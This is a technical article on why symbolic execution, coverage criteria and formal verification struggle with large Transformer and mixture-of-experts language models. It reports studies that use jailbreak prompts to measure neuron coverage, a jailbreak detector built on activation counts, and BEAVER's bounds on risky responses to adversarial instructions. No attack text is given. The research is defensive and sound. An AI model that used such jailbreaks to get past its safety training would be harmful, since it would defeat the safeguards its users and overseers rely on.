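In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 replaces ordinary softmax attention with Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. Each head in these layers keeps a 128 × 128 matrix and updates it with every token, so the work per token does not grow with the length of the text (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). "Linear" describes how the total work grows with text length. The layer is not a linear function of its input, because it multiplies quantities computed from the input and scales each query and key to unit length by dividing by the square root of a sum of squares.

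Other normalisation steps have a similar effect. A common type divides each number in a list by the list's root mean square. For the list (x, 1), this turns x into x / √((x² + 1)/2). If a later if-statement tests whether this value exceeds 0.5, the path condition contains a square root. Solvers can handle some polynomial constraints, but the effort rises steeply with the degree and the number of unknowns. For softmax, PyCT avoided the problem only by replacing the exponentials with constants, which made its formulas approximate.

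### Tokens as inputs and outputs

A solver can vary a pixel almost continuously, but a prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in K3 has about 160,000 entries. If the solver treats the numbers in a token's embedding as unknowns, it may return values that match no token, as happened when DeepCheck analysed film reviews. The solver can then classify a path as feasible even though no real prompt follows it. Restricting the search to real tokens still leaves about 10¹⁰⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

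The model produces one token, adds it to the input text, and runs again until it produces a special token that ends the response. The translated program therefore has a loop whose number of iterations depends on the input. K3's limit of 1,048,576 tokens keeps the tree of executions finite, but even a 1,000-token response requires about five billion unit evaluations.

Choosing a token is a real branch in the program. If the model always takes the token with the highest score, a tiny change in the input can reverse the order of two close scores and change the rest of the output. Many systems instead choose at random according to the tokens' probabilities, so a symbolic analysis would have to treat the random numbers as inputs too.

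Full coverage of this branch would require the model to produce every token at least once. Asking it to copy out a dictionary might achieve much of that. The score would measure whether the model can produce each token, not whether it does so in the right circumstances.

### Expert routing

The router's choice of experts is a more informative branch than the comparisons that find the maximum in softmax, because it changes what the model computes. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, K3's router scores all 896 experts with a sigmoid function and keeps the 16 highest. If the expert in 17th place overtakes the one in 16th, the layer uses its weights instead. The output can jump at this switch, because two experts with equal scores may give different results.

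There are about 7 × 10³³ ways to choose 16 experts from 896, and about 10^3,115 ways to do so in all 92 layers, which is too many to test. A tester could instead measure expert coverage, the share of experts that at least one token reaches. Full expert coverage is an easy target because each token reaches 16 experts per layer, and 56 tokens, about a paragraph, could in principle reach all 82,432 experts.

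A test that reaches an expert once exercises only part of what that expert does. *RouterInterp* (2026) examined which features of a token best predict that the router will choose a given expert. These features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters of meaning per expert in one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. A test that covers only one of these clusters could leave about ten others untested.

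In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) define a token's path as the sequence of top-ranked experts, one from each layer. A model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer has about 10²⁹ possible paths. They report that tokens cluster in a small fraction of these, with some paths taken mostly by punctuation and others by names or verbs of speech.

That fraction can still be far too large to test. In a sample of about 7 million tokens, the paths had an entropy of 22.20 bits, equivalent to about 4.8 million equally common paths. If every token had taken a different path, direct counting would have given about 22.7 bits. A tester running this sample would therefore still be finding new paths at the end.

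Many of the paths may be unnecessary. Gu and colleagues took a model early in its training, identified its most frequent paths, and continued training with only those allowed:

| Paths allowed | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46.22% |
| 100 | 48.18% |
| 500 | 48.86% |
| All | 48.71% |

A tester could cover 500 paths, so a developer who wanted measurable path coverage could restrict the routing in this way. But the experts and attention layers in each path would still process different tokens differently. A path would group tokens that use the same weights, without giving a simple formula for what happens to them.

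### Neuron coverage on language models

Because exact paths are so hard to use, researchers have mostly applied neuron coverage and its variants to language models. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested whether coverage responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and then added 500 of another kind: paraphrases of the ordinary queries, plain harmful requests, or jailbreaks. The table shows neuron coverage in the attention layers, measured at the last token of each query, and its relative increase with each addition:

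| Model | Threshold | Ordinary queries | With paraphrases | With harmful requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.1 | 37% | +1.94% | +3.60% | +7.94% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.25 | 51% | +3.20% | +10.37% | +18.87% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.75 | 53% | +4.78% | +7.54% | +24.07% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 50 | 30% | +2.70% | +3.40% | +10.05% |

The larger suites do not explain the whole effect. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 ordinary queries with jailbreaks and kept the total at 1,500, coverage still rose in all four models, by 5% to 18%. But many of the jailbreaks also differed from ordinary queries in using elaborate templates. Coverage rose even in OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, which have no safety training to bypass, and Zhou and colleagues suggest the unusual templates as one reason. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would have helped to separate the effect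 of the templates from that of bypassing safety training.

The thresholds are another weakness. Zhou and colleagues set them by hand, from 0.1 to 50, because typical activation values differ so much between models. The "neurons" in this study are the outputs of whole attention and feed-forward layers, so the thresholds do not correspond to if-statements, even in OPT-125M, which uses ReLUs.

Zhou and colleagues also built a jailbreak detector. It counts the active neurons in the attention layer of each block and passes the counts to a small classifier trained on 2,500 ordinary queries and 2,500 jailbreaks. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models and six sets of prompts. It was less reliable on TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary questions from a source not used in training, and wrongly flagged about 9% of them as jailbreaks for Llama-2 and 18% for Pythia. The detector shows that activation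 counts contain information about the type of prompt, but it does not use the coverage of a test suite, so its accuracy is not evidence that suites with higher coverage are better.

In the test-selection experiment, a new query counts as redundant if it raises coverage by less than the average paraphrase does. On 500 paraphrases and 500 jailbreaks, this rule sorted 84.6% of queries correctly for OPT-125M, 90.6% for Llama-2 and 83.6% for Pythia. A tester who already has a varied set of ordinary prompts faces a harder choice, because the prompts that expose errors may look much like the others.

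Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, come closer to testing that situation. They evaluated seven coverage criteria on Transformers including BERT, T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA. For the classification tasks, they began with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made small changes to the spelling or wording. Some changes altered the model's answer and others did not. In one pair of questions, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" produced an error. They then compared how much each kind of altered text added to coverage. For models that, like GPT-2 and LLaMA, predict text from left to right, the increases in percentage points included:

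| Criterion | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |

Across all models and settings, altered texts that caused errors increased coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than those that did not. Some of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small for a tester to identify which inputs will expose errors. Nearly all of the increase came from adding altered text, whether or not it caused errors.

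This helps explain the more encouraging results for jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues compared prompts that differed greatly in style and content, while Ren and colleagues compared nearly identical texts that had different effects on the answer. Coverage appears to depend on how unusual an input is, whether or not the model handles it correctly.

Ren and colleagues found coverage more useful for measuring variety. It rose as expected with the spread of the texts in 26 of 33 settings, and with the balance between classes in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of adversarial examples only slightly (the paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56%). They conclude that the criteria remain "largely a placebo for the core task of revealing adversarial errors".

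Neuron coverage depends on the threshold here too. On the same classification texts, Llama-2's coverage was 96.6% with a threshold of 0.25, 60.3% with 0.5 and 37.1% with 0.75. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's value over all the tokens in a text, so a neuron that responds strongly to one word may count as inactive.

Storage requirements limit the choice of criteria for larger models. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal values for 8,000 queries, so they left out criteria that require each neuron's range over the training data, such as k-multisection coverage. Ren and colleagues could include k-multisection coverage because they fine-tuned their models on much smaller datasets.

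### Formal bounds

Softmax attention also makes bounds loose for verifiers that calculate them instead of following paths. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, improve one step of the calculation. Given a lower and an upper limit for each attention score, this step finds the smallest possible softmax-weighted average of some fixed values. They prove that the minimum occurs when the scores of the smallest values are at their upper limits and the rest are at their lower limits, so only the dividing point is unknown.

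For example, if the values are −1, 0 and 2 and each score is between 0 and 1, setting each score to one of its limits gives eight combinations. The verifier needs to check only four of them, one for each dividing point. The minimum is about −0.15, with the first score at 1 and the other two at 0. For K tokens, the method checks K + 1 combinations instead of 2ᴷ.

On small attention models that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, this raised the share of correctly classified images proved robust from 20.3% to 77.8%, for pixel changes of up to 0.03. With all ten digits, the share was only 1.2%. The calculation is exact for each row of attention scores if the scores are independent, but they all come from the same image. It also assumes exact arithmetic. In a test on synthetic attention models, it proved robustness in 18% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more.

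*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead proposes matching types of Transformer with well-understood models of computation, such as automata, so that known theorems about those models can show what a Transformer can do.

The largest Transformer with recently proved bounds appears to be a language model with 70 billion parameters. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) analysed five open-weight models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters. For a fixed prompt, it proves lower and upper bounds on the probability that the response has a given property, such as containing no private data, insecure code or toxic language. A separate program, called an oracle, checks whether a complete response has the property.

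BEAVER explores responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. It always extends the most probable unfinished response and runs the oracle on complete ones. Suppose a response begins with "no" with probability 0.6, "yes" with probability 0.3, and something else with probability 0.1. The model stops after "no" 90% of the time and after "yes" 80% of the time, and of these two complete responses, only "no" has the desired property. BEAVER has then found an acceptable response with probability 0.54 and an unacceptable one with probability 0.24. The remaining 0.22 is unresolved, so the probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.54 and 0.76. If the developer requires at least 0.9, BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky.

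This tree resembles the one in symbolic execution, but its branches are choices of token. BEAVER uses only the probabilities that the model computes in an ordinary run, not the network's internals, so it can handle smooth activations and attention without difficulty. With the same budget, it certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based verifier did.

Each proof covers only one exact prompt, so changing a single word requires a new search. To assess prompts more generally, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled from a collection of adversarial instructions wrapped around the same requests and ran BEAVER on each sample. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection was risky for every model and task. The 42% figure is a statistical estimate and applies only to the collection they sampled.
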